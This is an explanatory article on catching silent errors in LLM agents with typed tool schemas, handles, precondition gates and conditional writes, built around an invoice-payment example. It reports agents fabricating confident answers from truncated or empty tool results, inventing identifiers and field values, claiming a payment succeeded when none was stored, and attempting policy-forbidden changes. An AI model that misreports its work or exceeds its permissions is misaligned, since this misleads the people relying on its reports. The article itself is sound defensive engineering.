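# Assertions and invariants for catching silent errors in AI agents

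## Silent errors, fail-fast design and the kinds of check

An assertion is a condition that a program tests while it runs and that must be true if the program is working correctly. If the condition is false, the program stops or reports the problem. Programmers have long used assertions to find mistakes in ordinary software. They now also write them for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as searching a database or sending a payment. Many of an agent's mistakes are silent errors, which are wrong outputs or actions that raise no exception, error code or other signal. For example, an agent may send a well-formed request and receive a success code even though the action was wrong.

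### Agent pipelines, tool calls and harnesses

An agent pipeline is a program in which a language model chooses or fills in steps whose results feed later steps. The model only produces text, and the ordinary code around it, called the harness, does the rest. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani defines the harness as everything except the model.

A tool is a function that the harness can run for the model, such as a database query or a request to another company's web service. The harness sends the model the task and a description of each tool, including a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the fields the tool expects, with their types and permitted values. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives a value for each field. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop usually continues until the model replies without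 calling a tool.

A payment tool's schema might require a supplier number, a positive amount and a date. A call that pays the wrong supplier the wrong amount can still meet all three requirements.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Many errors never lead to a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

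*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a case that includes a fault, an error and a failure. An agent asks a catalog service how many samples match two conditions. The fault is in the service's documentation, which gives one filter a slightly wrong name. The service ignores the unknown filter, counts the samples that match the other condition alone and returns that number with HTTP status 200, which signals success. The agent now holds a wrong count, which is the error. The failure occurs when the agent reports that count to the user.

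Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, and 11 returned a success status with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one of them. Ten returned the full unfiltered count for at least one request with a misnamed filter, and in the worst case that count was 691 times too large.

When one component delivers a wrong result, Avižienis and colleagues treat that failure as a fault in any component that receives the result, where it can cause a new error and a new failure. They call a failure "signaled" if a detecting mechanism gives a warning and "unsignaled" if none does. (They use "silent failure" only for a component that delivers no output at all.) The detecting mechanism can also go wrong, either by missing a failure or by raising a false alarm when the service was correct.

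### Why a wrong answer is worse than no answer

When an error stops a component, somebody notices because the next step has no input, but if the component keeps running, it passes a plausible wrong value to the next step.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) planted faults in the tools of four agents over 2,100 runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure, meaning the agent gave no result or said the data was unavailable, and 15.3% ended in a confident wrong answer. When the tool returned a truncated but plausible result, confident wrong answers rose to 38.3%. One agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this mechanism silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts the bad data on first contact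 and builds on it. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. The kind of fault explained only 6.1% of the variation in wrong answers, and the choice of model only 3.8%.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice faults, using six models on multi-step tasks in simulated environments. The models treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent. Even the lower figure may overstate how well they detect faults, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded.

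In the same experiment, however, corrupting a value had little effect on the final state. Runs with a corrupted value ended in the same state as a clean run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two clean runs. Kraishan's explanation is that a wrong value the agent only reads changes its report but not the environment. The damage depends on whether later steps act on the value, as they do in a pipeline that moves money.

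### Fail-stop and fail-fast

Computer scientists first met this problem in hardware. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed designing systems around a processor that halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, explained that a malfunctioning processor can leave wrong information where other processors read it and act on it. A fail-stop processor therefore halts instead of making a wrong change that others could see, lets the other processors detect that it has halted, and preserves part of its storage so that one of them can take over the work.

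Real processors do not behave like this, so Schneider built an approximation. It withstands up to *k* failures by running the same program on *k* + 1 processors, while a further set of processes compares their requests to write to shared storage. If the requests disagree, the group halts. The guarantee ends when more than *k* components fail, and no finite amount of hardware can remove that limit, because enough failures could disable all the detection. The processes compare write requests because other processors can see the effects of a failure only by reading the storage. The same reasoning suggests testing an agent's work before a later step reads a value and before a tool changes anything outside the pipeline.

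Jim Gray, who worked at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, applied the idea to software. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), he analyzed failures that customers reported over seven months. He excluded early problems with new products and some disc failures. Of the remaining 107 failures, 42% came from system administration and 25% from software. Since nobody could remove every bug from millions of lines of code, he wanted each software module to be fail-fast, meaning that it either works correctly or detects the fault, signals the failure and stops. Programmers achieve this by "defensive programming", in which a module routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures.

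Gray saw stopping as useful partly because he conjectured that most faults left in mature software are "soft", so a retry from a clean state usually succeeds. A retry does not help with the misnamed filter, where the same request returns the same wrong count every time. An agent that stops there has to change the request or get help from a person.

*Fail Fast* (Shore, 2004) applies the principle to everyday programming. Suppose a program looks up its maximum number of connections in a settings file, but a typing mistake has left the entry missing. One version of the code silently uses 10 instead. Customers later experience slowdowns, and the cause takes days to find. The fail-fast version stops at once with a message that names the missing entry and the file, and the repair takes half a minute. Shore recommends placing assertions where parts of a system meet and leaving them switched on after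 release. Failing fast need not stop the whole program. A batch program, for example, can abandon one transaction, alert an administrator and go on to the next.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

To say what a program should test, programmers use a notation from the logic of programs, a field that Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. The notation, now known as a Hoare triple, is

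{P} C {Q}

and it means that if P is true before the command C starts, then Q is true when C finishes. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. (Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, put the braces around the command instead.)

Hoare's example is a program that uses repeated subtraction to divide *x* by *y*. It starts with a remainder *r* equal to *x* and a quotient *q* of 0. As long as *r* is at least *y*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. For 17 divided by 5, the remainder goes 17, 12, 7, 2 while the quotient goes 0, 1, 2, 3. The postcondition is that *r* is smaller than *y* and that *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*; here, 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. The equation also holds after each earlier pass, when 17 = 12 + 5 × 1 and then 17 = 7 + 5 × 2. It is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every checkpoint, whatever actions the program has taken.

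A triple covers only runs that finish. If *y* is 0, this program keeps subtracting 0 forever, and the triple is still true because no run finishes. A programmer who wants the program to always finish adds the precondition that *y* is greater than 0.

Triples also chain. If C₁ guarantees R when P holds, and C₂ guarantees Q when R holds, then running C₁ and then C₂ guarantees Q when P holds. Every pipeline relies on this rule. A silent error breaks the chain when C₁ finishes without establishing R and C₂ starts anyway.

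### Design by contract

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, uses these conditions to divide responsibility between a routine and the software that calls it. He compares the caller to a client who hires a courier in Paris. The client must provide a package that weighs at most 5 kilograms and measures no more than 2 meters in any dimension, and must pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver the package within four hours, but has no obligation if it exceeds the limits.

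In software, the caller is the client, whose duties are the precondition, and the routine is the courier, whose duty is the postcondition. A broken precondition means a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition means a bug in the routine. Meyer adds the class invariant, a consistency rule for every object of a class. An object must satisfy the invariant when it is created, and every public routine must preserve it. A routine may break the invariant temporarily while it runs, but if it doesn't restore the invariant by the time it finishes, the bug is in the routine.

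This scheme does not settle the case of the misnamed filter. The agent followed the documentation and the service ran as coded, but the contract itself was wrong. Avižienis and colleagues would class this as a specification fault.

Meyer and Gray disagree about how much to check. Meyer rejects defensive programming, arguing that redundant tests add code and more code brings more bugs. In his view, either the caller or the routine it calls should be responsible for each condition, but not both. The caller doesn't need to test a precondition if the previous routine's postcondition already implies it.

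### When the command is a model call

Hoare's paper starts from the premise that, in principle, a programmer can deduce everything a program will do from its text. This premise fails when C is a call to a language model. The harness code contains the request, but the reply depends on the model's learned parameters and often on random sampling. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same model on the same task, with no fault planted, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Nothing in the harness code implies that the total in the model's reply is the total on the invoice, so the code doesn't guarantee Q, although Q may hold very often.

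What a programmer can do is put a test after the call:

{P} C; assert Q {Q}

This triple is true whatever the model returns, because the run gets past the test only if Q holds. The next step can then rely on Q, and the chain of triples works again. But the triple doesn't guarantee that any invoice gets through, since a pipeline that rejected every invoice would also satisfy it. Q also covers only what the programmer could express as a test. Code can easily confirm that a total is a positive number, but it can't confirm that the total matches the one printed on the page unless it has another source for that number.

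Asking the model to check tool results is no substitute for assertions. Kraishan instructed two model variants to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. They detected 59.6% of well-formed wrong values with this instruction, compared with 60.6% without it.

This also changes the argument between Meyer and Gray. Meyer's rule against redundant tests depends on being able to trust one side to meet its obligations, and a model call offers no such assurance. Meyer accepts that defensive programming may be the only reasonable approach where assertions have not fixed each party's duties. For agents, Gray's habit of checking everything seems better suited to the points where a model's output enters ordinary code, but Meyer's rule still makes sense in the code after that point.

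### An invoice as a running example

A company uses an agent to handle bills from its suppliers. One invoice reads as follows.

| Item | Quantity | Unit price | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | 3 | 200.00 | 600.00 |
| Second line | 1 | 600.00 | 600.00 |
| Net | | | 1,200.00 |
| Tax at 20% | | | 240.00 |
| Total | | | 1,440.00 |

The agent has four things to do. It reads the invoice and fills in a record with these fields. It finds the matching purchase order, the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price. It obtains a manager's approval, and then it schedules the payment. Here are five ways in which the job can go wrong while every tool call returns a success code:

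1. The model swaps two digits and records the total as 1,404.00.
2. The model copies the first line twice, so the record shows 3 units at 200.00 and again 3 units at 200.00. The net amount is still 1,200.00, but the goods are wrong.
3. The search tool ignores the supplier filter and returns a different supplier's order, also for 1,200.00. The agent accepts it as the match.
4. The agent schedules the payment before the manager has approved the invoice. The approval arrives an hour later, and the file looks complete.
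5. The payment tool returns a success code but stores no payment. The agent reports the invoice as paid, as it might also do without having called the tool at all.

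## Typed tool interfaces and what a type can rule out

A typed tool interface combines a tool's schema with a validator, code that rejects any call that does not fit the schema. The validator runs before the tool, so a badly formed call produces an error message instead of a wrong action. A value that fits the schema passes even if it is wrong.

Tool definitions also contain advice in ordinary language, but only the schema is enforced. Suppose a payment tool has a currency field described as "three-letter code, e.g. EUR". This discourages the value "euros", but a model can still send it, and the result depends on the bank's server. If the schema instead permits only EUR, GBP and USD, the harness rejects the call before it reaches the bank.

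Constrained decoding can guarantee the form of a call because it stops a model from producing any text that would break the schema. In the blog post *better models worse tools*, a strict mode for tool calls eliminated failures that had affected about 20% of attempts in one user's session.

### Six constraints on a payment tool

The table shows six kinds of constraint applied to the tool that pays the invoice for 1,440.00, ordered roughly by how many values each lets the model choose from.

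| Constraint | On the payment tool | Rejects | Still accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base type | The amount is a number | "about 1,440" | −1,440.00 |
| Format | The payment date has the form year-month-day | "next Friday" | A date in the wrong year |
| Numeric range | The amount is above 0 and at most 10,000 | 144,000.00 | 1,404.00 |
| Closed list | The currency is EUR, GBP or USD | "euros" | USD for an invoice in euros |
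| Distinct identifier types | Supplier numbers and order numbers have different types | An order number in the supplier field | Another supplier's number |
| Issued handle | The order is one that the last search returned | An invented order | The wrong order from the search |

Types can differ greatly in how much they rule out. Suppose a company has 400 suppliers, and supplier numbers consist of "SUP-" and five digits. A format rule accepts 100,000 values, 99,600 of which match no supplier. A closed list accepts only the 400 real numbers, and a handle might leave a choice of two or three.

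Most programs store supplier numbers and order numbers as plain text, so passing one in place of the other raises no error. In many languages, a programmer can declare a separate type for each, and the compiler then rejects code that mixes them. A model's tool call arrives as text, though, without the declared types. The values themselves therefore have to differ, for example by starting with "SUP-" or "PO-", so that a format rule can tell them apart. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends naming a field "user_id" instead of "user". A clear name makes a mix-up less likely but doesn't prevent it the way a format rule does.

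A schema can also forbid fields it does not list. The strict mode described in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* requires this setting. The setting would catch the misnamed filter that Dip and colleagues found, if the schema has the right name. If a programmer copied the schema from the mistaken documentation, the validator would accept the wrong name and reject the right one.

None of the six constraints, applied as in the table, catches any of the five errors in the invoice example. The swapped total of 1,404.00 is a positive number below 10,000. The duplicated invoice line has the right types throughout. The other supplier's order came from a real search, so it has a valid handle. A payment before approval looks the same as a payment after it. A rule about the call's arguments does not cover what the tool does with them.

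A schema may turn detectable mistakes into undetectable ones. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave a model the same constraints either as prose or as a schema. With the schema, the average number of invalid calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, but the average number of valid calls that did not fit the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Their total rose slightly, from 6.32 to 6.75. This was a pilot with one very small model that solved none of the tasks, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over to current agents.

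### Handles that the harness issues

A handle is a label that the harness gives to a record it has found. Suppose the agent searches for purchase orders and the harness finds two. The harness shows them to the model as order 1 and order 2, without their real numbers. The payment tool accepts only 1 or 2, and the harness replaces whichever the model picks with the real number. The model never writes a real order number, so it cannot make one up.

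Models can make up identifiers when a field accepts any text. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that analyzed data from a simulated factory. To check the quality of the bonding station, it searched for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was "S4", so the search returned zero rows. The agent took this to mean that the station had no recorded failures, so it reported that the quality was excellent. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifier values.

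Anthropic found that replacing long random identifiers with readable names, or with numbers counting up from 0, made its model Claude more precise in retrieval tasks because it invented less. But short numbers make errors harder to catch. If the model writes 2 instead of 1, it still names a real order, whereas an error in a long random identifier almost certainly matches no order, so the validator can reject it.

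Handles add a step because the model must look something up before it can act. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by rewriting one set of tools in many equivalent forms and running eleven models on the same 2,748 tasks. In one form, the model first had to exchange a value from the user's request for a handle. Some models couldn't manage the extra call, but those that could did at least as well as with the original tools. Two other designs that spread an action over several calls did much more harm, often reducing earlier models' scores to near zero. One of these made the model open a transaction, write the arguments one at a time and then commit. A programmer therefore has to test a stricter interface on the model that will use it.

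The list of handles must also be complete. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests in which two customers matched a request but the lookup tool returned only one of them, sometimes the wrong one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest models in the test, then changed the wrong customer's account. Typed handles would not have prevented these errors, because a handle from the incomplete lookup would have been valid. The errors disappeared when the lookup returned both customers.

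The strongest option is to remove the field. If the program already has the number of the order a customer selected, OpenAI advises giving the model a refund tool with no parameters and letting the code supply the number. Similarly, the payment tool could take only a handle for the invoice, while the harness reads the supplier and the amount from the stored record. The model then couldn't miscopy the total when it calls the tool, though a total it had misread earlier would still go through. The tool could also require an approval handle that the harness creates only when the manager approves, which would rule out the early payment in the example.

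### Constraints in the description and constraints in the schema

Most published interfaces give a validator few constraints to check. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of web services. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a closed list of values, and 15.2% had any constraint that a program could check, such as a list, a pattern or a numeric bound. Some of the others need no constraint, since a search phrase, for example, can be any text. But in 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one constraint appeared in the prose but not in the schema.

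To see what happens when a caller breaks such a constraint, Li and colleagues sent four requests to a commercial service that searches for people by seniority and company size. The service returned a success code for all four.

| Seniority | Employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | (no filter) | 160,884 |

The service writes ranges with a comma, so the first request correctly filters for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The second uses a synonym that the service does not support, and returns no results. The third writes the range with a hyphen, which the service cannot parse, so it ignores the filter and returns the same count as with no filter. Li and colleagues call this a silent drop. They consider it more dangerous than an empty result, which might at least make someone suspicious.

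Their probe looks for such failures automatically by making three kinds of call for each parameter:

- Call C leaves the parameter out.
- Call A adds a valid value.
- Call B adds a slightly altered value, such as a synonym, a different spelling or a number out of range.

The probe then compares the number of results and the first five rows. If the service or the validator rejects B, the error is explicit. If B gives the same result as A, the service interpreted the altered value correctly. If B is empty and A is not, the failure is a silent empty result. If B gives the same result as C, the failure is a silent drop. In the remaining cases, the service interpreted the value as something else.

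When calls A and C give the same result, the filter has no visible effect on that query, so the probe excludes the parameter. The probe also makes call C twice to measure how much the data changes on its own. One query returned 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042.

Li and colleagues scored 219 altered values on services from 27 vendors and set aside those that a service had interpreted correctly. When the schema contained a checkable constraint, none of the 111 cases failed silently, compared with 44 of 61 when only the description stated the constraint.

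This contrast shows that a general-purpose validator catches schema violations and that many servers fail silently on mistakes it can't detect. It doesn't show that vendors with better schemas run more careful servers, because every request went through Monid, a company that resells access to many services and checks each request against the schema. Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, and those requests never reached the vendor. The validator's messages were also more useful. All 113 of its rejections named the faulty parameter and listed the legal values, whereas the vendors' 14 rejections reported only that the input was invalid.

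The sample is limited to services available through Monid that read data without changing it and cost at most two cents per call. The software could generate valid test values more easily for parameters with a list or an example, which may have skewed the selection. The probe also excluded 42 parameters for having no visible effect. The services may always ignore some of these, so the true rate of silent failure could be higher. All four authors list Monid as an affiliation and disclose this as a competing interest, though the audit of public documents does not depend on the company.

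### Synonyms that return nothing

Li and colleagues gave ordinary search tasks to twelve models from eight families. One tool had a department filter that accepted 18 terms, but its description gave only one of them, "executive", as an example. For tasks about engineers or information security staff, the models sent reasonable words such as "engineering" and "security". The service accepted neither, and returned zero rows with a success code. All 88 attempts failed. When the researchers put the accepted terms into the schema as a closed list and changed nothing else, none of 89 attempts failed.

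Listing every accepted value in the description worked nearly as well as a closed list in the schema. For two filters documented this way, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. Some filters don't need a list at all. One service accepted only two-letter language codes and did not document them, yet every model sent the right ones because the codes are a public standard. A filter is dangerous when the model can neither read nor guess the values it accepts. A closed list in the schema still has an advantage over prose because a validator can reject any value outside it, which models sent in 3 of 395 calls.

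Without the list, the agents could not repair the error. Of 94 complete runs that ended with zero rows, only 11 included a second attempt with another value, and none of those succeeded. The accepted term for information security staff was "it", which no model found by trying synonyms. One model removed the filter and received more than 42 million rows. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

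The vendor had not published the accepted terms, so the researchers had to find them by trying many words. A programmer who writes a schema from the vendor's documentation has the same problem, and if the schema omitted valid terms, the validator would reject correct calls.

### Requests weakened to the nearest value

A closed list can cause a different error when the right value is missing from it. In the same study, a car search service described its condition filter as "used or new" but also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned (used cars that have passed a manufacturer's or dealer's inspection). When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts, and the service returned plausible cars of the wrong kind.

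Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. Their three-call probe cannot detect it, because "used" is a valid value and the filter works as it should. Only a comparison with the user's request reveals the error. Putting the full vocabulary into the schema reduced such errors from 23 of 179 to 0 of 176.

That repair worked because the service had a term for what the user wanted, but the department filter may not have one. The accepted terms that Li and colleagues published include "it", "product" and "research", but none clearly means engineering. A model that has to choose from this list will get some rows, and the probe will record no failure even if many of the people are not engineers. The 0 of 89 therefore shows that the empty results disappeared, but some searches may still have found the wrong people.

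The payment tool has the same weakness. If an invoice is in Swiss francs and the schema allows only EUR, GBP and USD, every call that passes the schema has the wrong currency. The list of currencies needs a value such as "other", and the harness has to stop the payment when it receives that value.

### Required fields and invented values

A required field has a similar effect when the information does not exist. If the schema requires a purchase order number and the invoice has none, the model has to put something in the field to return a valid record.

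In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested this by asking thirteen models about information missing from their input. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies' text. The models had to describe how people had reacted. In ordinary prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for the sentiment of the replies, it invented one in all 40 trials. Ten of the thirteen models did so every time.

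In a second test, whether GPT-5.5 invented a value depended on the field's type. The input was a record of a customer's phone call with no transcript. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a closed list, and it invented a mood in all 20 trials. It also had to supply a quotation as free text, but it never invented one and instead wrote that none was available. The stricter type protects against unknown synonyms, but it led to more invented values here because it left no room for a disclaimer. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models in the test filled in every field correctly.

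Adding a value that means "unknown" helps some models much more than others. GPT-5.5 stopped inventing reactions, and Claude Opus 4.8 invented them in only 9% of trials. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented them in 90%, and the nine models with downloadable weights in 60 to 100%. Five of those nine also ran under constrained decoding, with "insufficient evidence" among the permitted values, and never chose it for the sentiment field. Telling a model not to infer sentiment didn't help much. Usman tried this with six models, in ten trials each, and for four of the models the required field overrode the instruction. These results come from artificial inputs and from models older than GPT-6, so a programmer would need to repeat the test on the model in use.

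Some common practices encourage models to invent values. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the guide to its feature for enforcing schemas, requires the programmer to mark every field as required, so a field is optional in effect only if the programmer allows the value null, which stands for "no value". The guide also warns that a model may hallucinate if the input has nothing to do with the schema. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models extract data from images, tells the model to use the first value on the list of allowed values if a required value is missing and the schema has no default. In a payment pipeline whose list of currencies began with euros, a model following that rule would record every unreadable currency as euros.

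Optional fields can cause errors. When Li and colleagues showed models a search tool with all twenty of its parameters, two of the models filled in a value in every call that they could not have known, such as the marker for the next page of results, while five others never did. Showing the models only the three fields that the task needed solved the problem.

The schema should allow null for the purchase order number, and the harness should send the invoice to a person when it receives null. Some models will still invent a number, so the harness can also search the invoice text for the number the model returned.

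## Preconditions: checking an action before it runs

A schema cannot show whether a manager has approved an invoice, so the harness has to look at the company's records. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function that does this before a tool runs:

gate(tool name, arguments, current state) → allow or reject

A gate only reads, so running it changes nothing. It also makes no model calls, so it always gives the same verdict on the same action in the same state. A reviewer model, a second language model that judges whether a proposed action is allowed, may give different verdicts in the same situation.

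### A gate for the invoice payment

Suppose the payment tool takes an invoice number, an order number and an amount, and the harness looks up the supplier's bank details itself. The gate could look like this:

```
payment_gate(tool, arguments, state):
    if tool is not "schedule_payment": allow
    invoice = state.invoice(arguments.invoice)
    order   = state.order(arguments.order)
    if invoice.paid:
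        reject "invoice already paid"
    if order.supplier is not invoice.supplier:
        reject "order belongs to another supplier"
    if arguments.amount is not order.total_with_tax:
        reject "amount differs from order"
    if arguments.amount is not invoice.approved_amount:
        reject "no approval for this amount"
    allow
```

If the agent tries to pay before the manager has approved the invoice, the call goes through five steps:

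1. The harness intercepts the call, so the payment tool does not run yet.
2. The gate reads the invoice and the order from the company's database.
3. The first three tests pass, but the approved amount is empty, so the gate rejects the call.
4. The harness sends the model a structured reason in place of the tool's result, with the rule that failed and the value the gate found.
5. The model makes a new plan, such as asking the manager for approval and trying again later.

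This gate stops three of the five errors in the invoice example. The swapped total of 1,404.00 differs from the order, the other supplier's order fails the supplier test, and the early payment fails the approval test. The gate misses the duplicated invoice line because it leaves the total unchanged. It also misses the payment that the tool fails to store, because that failure happens after the gate has run.

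Whether the gate works also depends on who can write to the records. If the agent could fill in the approved amount, it could approve its own payments. The gates in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) take facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's statements. Yu and colleagues also point out that the form of a rule matters when a fact is missing. If the manager hasn't made a decision, "reject if the manager refused" lets the payment through, while "allow only if the manager approved" blocks it.

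The gate can crash, for example when the order number does not exist. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail-open, so the harness records the crash and lets the call through. This keeps a bug in the gate from blocking good calls. For payments, a fail-closed gate, which blocks the call instead, seems safer because a late payment usually costs less than a wrong one.

### Forbidden actions that the tools accept

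Reddy and colleagues tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The airline's tools enforce little of that policy. For instance, the cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists, even though the policy forbids many cancellations. An agent that misapplies the policy therefore gets a success code and leaves the database in the wrong state. With GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive model, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

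The researchers wrote four gates, covering cancellations, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent had not read. The last gate depends on the agent's earlier actions as well as the database. Across 50 tasks with five trials each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A replication with new random seeds and 15 trials per task gave almost the same result, rising from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five trials, up from 8%.

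Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks on which a gate rejected at least one call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In one task, the customer gave a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. In tests with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, agents with gates solved this task in all 16 runs, and agents without them at most once in 16. The gate used the actual time from the database instead of the customer's claim.

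In a smaller test, the success rate of GPT-5.2, a stronger model, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they did not replicate it and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates rejected calls in 43 of 250 trials, which shows that the stronger model still attempted forbidden changes.

Some of the improvement may come from the rejection messages, which tell the agent what went wrong. The researchers also tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them. They did not test whether a clearer prompt would have worked as well.

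### How often each gate was right

When a deterministic gate is wrong, it makes the same mistake every time. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the block as correct if that solution also avoided the call. They audited five gates, including one left out of the main test. They also removed each gate in turn and measured the change in the success rate.

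| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success without it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the benefit. All of its blocks were correct, which supports this conclusion, but the removal test supports it only weakly. Removing that gate lowered success by 2 points, far less than the overall gain of about 12, and removing the passenger gate raised success even though all nine of its blocks were correct. The table gives no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise. The evidence on the baggage gate is clearer, since 40 of its 42 blocks stopped a call that the reference solution makes.

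An agent may still fail a task after a gate correctly blocks an action. On one task, the gate protected the database, but the agent kept running into the same rejection without finding a permitted alternative. It failed all five trials, and the customer didn't get what they needed.

Gates can also block the actions that would satisfy them. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn a written policy into gates, the sentence "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication. Another rule, meant to make the agent check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers found this mistake by replaying old conversations through the gate, which refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. A programmer can test any new gate this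 way before switching it on.

### When gates add little

In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already refuse many forbidden changes and return an error. Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from adding gates there. With gates, success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be due to chance, and they attribute most of it to a bug in a gate that blocked corrected retries. On another benchmark, a gate that checked calls against the schema never rejected anything in 200 test cases.

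Yu and colleagues also found no improvement in retail success, but the share of the retail agent's data-changing calls that broke the policy was 30.8% without gates and 6.9% with them. The most common violation was acting without the customer's confirmation. A run can pass even if the agent never asked, because the benchmark mainly scores the final database. If the policy is read as letting one "yes" cover several announced changes, the violation rate was 13.6% without gates and 5.3% with them.

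On the airline tasks, gates reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that changed data. Partly as a result, the agent completed far fewer of these calls, 116 instead of 353. Its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which is not a statistically significant increase, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose significantly, from 23% to 37%.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared gates with weaker ways of using the same information. An agent managed procurement projects in which some steps were finished, blocked or canceled. Given only the conversation, a large model completed 38% of the projects without error. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and an instruction at each turn, such as "already done", raised it to 84%. Adding a gate that refused forbidden actions raised it to 98%. The difference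 between instructions and the gate was no longer significant when the model reasoned before each turn. On the airline tasks, a gate raised the large model's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not help a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. How much a gate helps therefore depends on how often the agent would otherwise break the rule.

### When the state changes after the check

The state that a gate checks can change before the action runs. Suppose the gate confirms that the manager has approved an invoice, but the manager withdraws the approval just before the tool sends the payment. The payment then goes out without a valid approval, even though the gate worked as designed. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the security term "time-of-check to time-of-use" to this problem in agents.

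Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the problem on a real database with 16 operations, such as deleting files and granting access. When they forced another program's change into the gap between check and action, 45.5% of decisions led to an unsafe change, the same share as with no check. With realistic timing and heavy load, up to 66.0% of attempts without a check were unsafe, compared with at most 0.2% with a separate check immediately before the write. Most changes arrived while the agent was thinking, before the check, and few fell into the much shorter gap after it.

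The programmer can close the gap completely by putting the condition inside the write. For the invoice, the database command would be "mark invoice 17 as scheduled where its approved amount is 1,440.00 and it is unpaid". The database tests the condition and makes the change as one operation, so nothing can alter the invoice in between. If the command changes no rows, the condition was false, and the harness doesn't send the payment.

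A simpler method is to give each record a version number that goes up with every change, and to reject the write if the number has changed since the agent read the record. In the experiment, this prevented every unsafe write that the researchers had specified. But it also blocked 80% of the writes that were still safe, because the number goes up even when someone changes only a comment. Conditions inside the write blocked none of these safe writes. With conditions, 74.4% of decisions ended safely and successfully, compared with 38.1% with version numbers.

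The harness has to store the version number itself. When the model had to repeat the number in its call, some models often wrote a different one, which sometimes matched the version the record had just been updated to. The check then passed, and 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write.

A condition protects only the facts it checks. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and the conditions failed to stop any of them in any trial. One was the deletion of a file that another record had just started to use. Adding a search for such records to the delete command did not prevent this, because a new one could appear while the command was running. The deletion became safe only when the program deleting the file and the program adding the new use both had to lock the file's record first. Such a lock may be unavailable for an approval stored in another company's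 system. In the experiment, checking permission in a separate service led to unsafe writes in 9.1% of decisions when other changes occurred between the check and the write.

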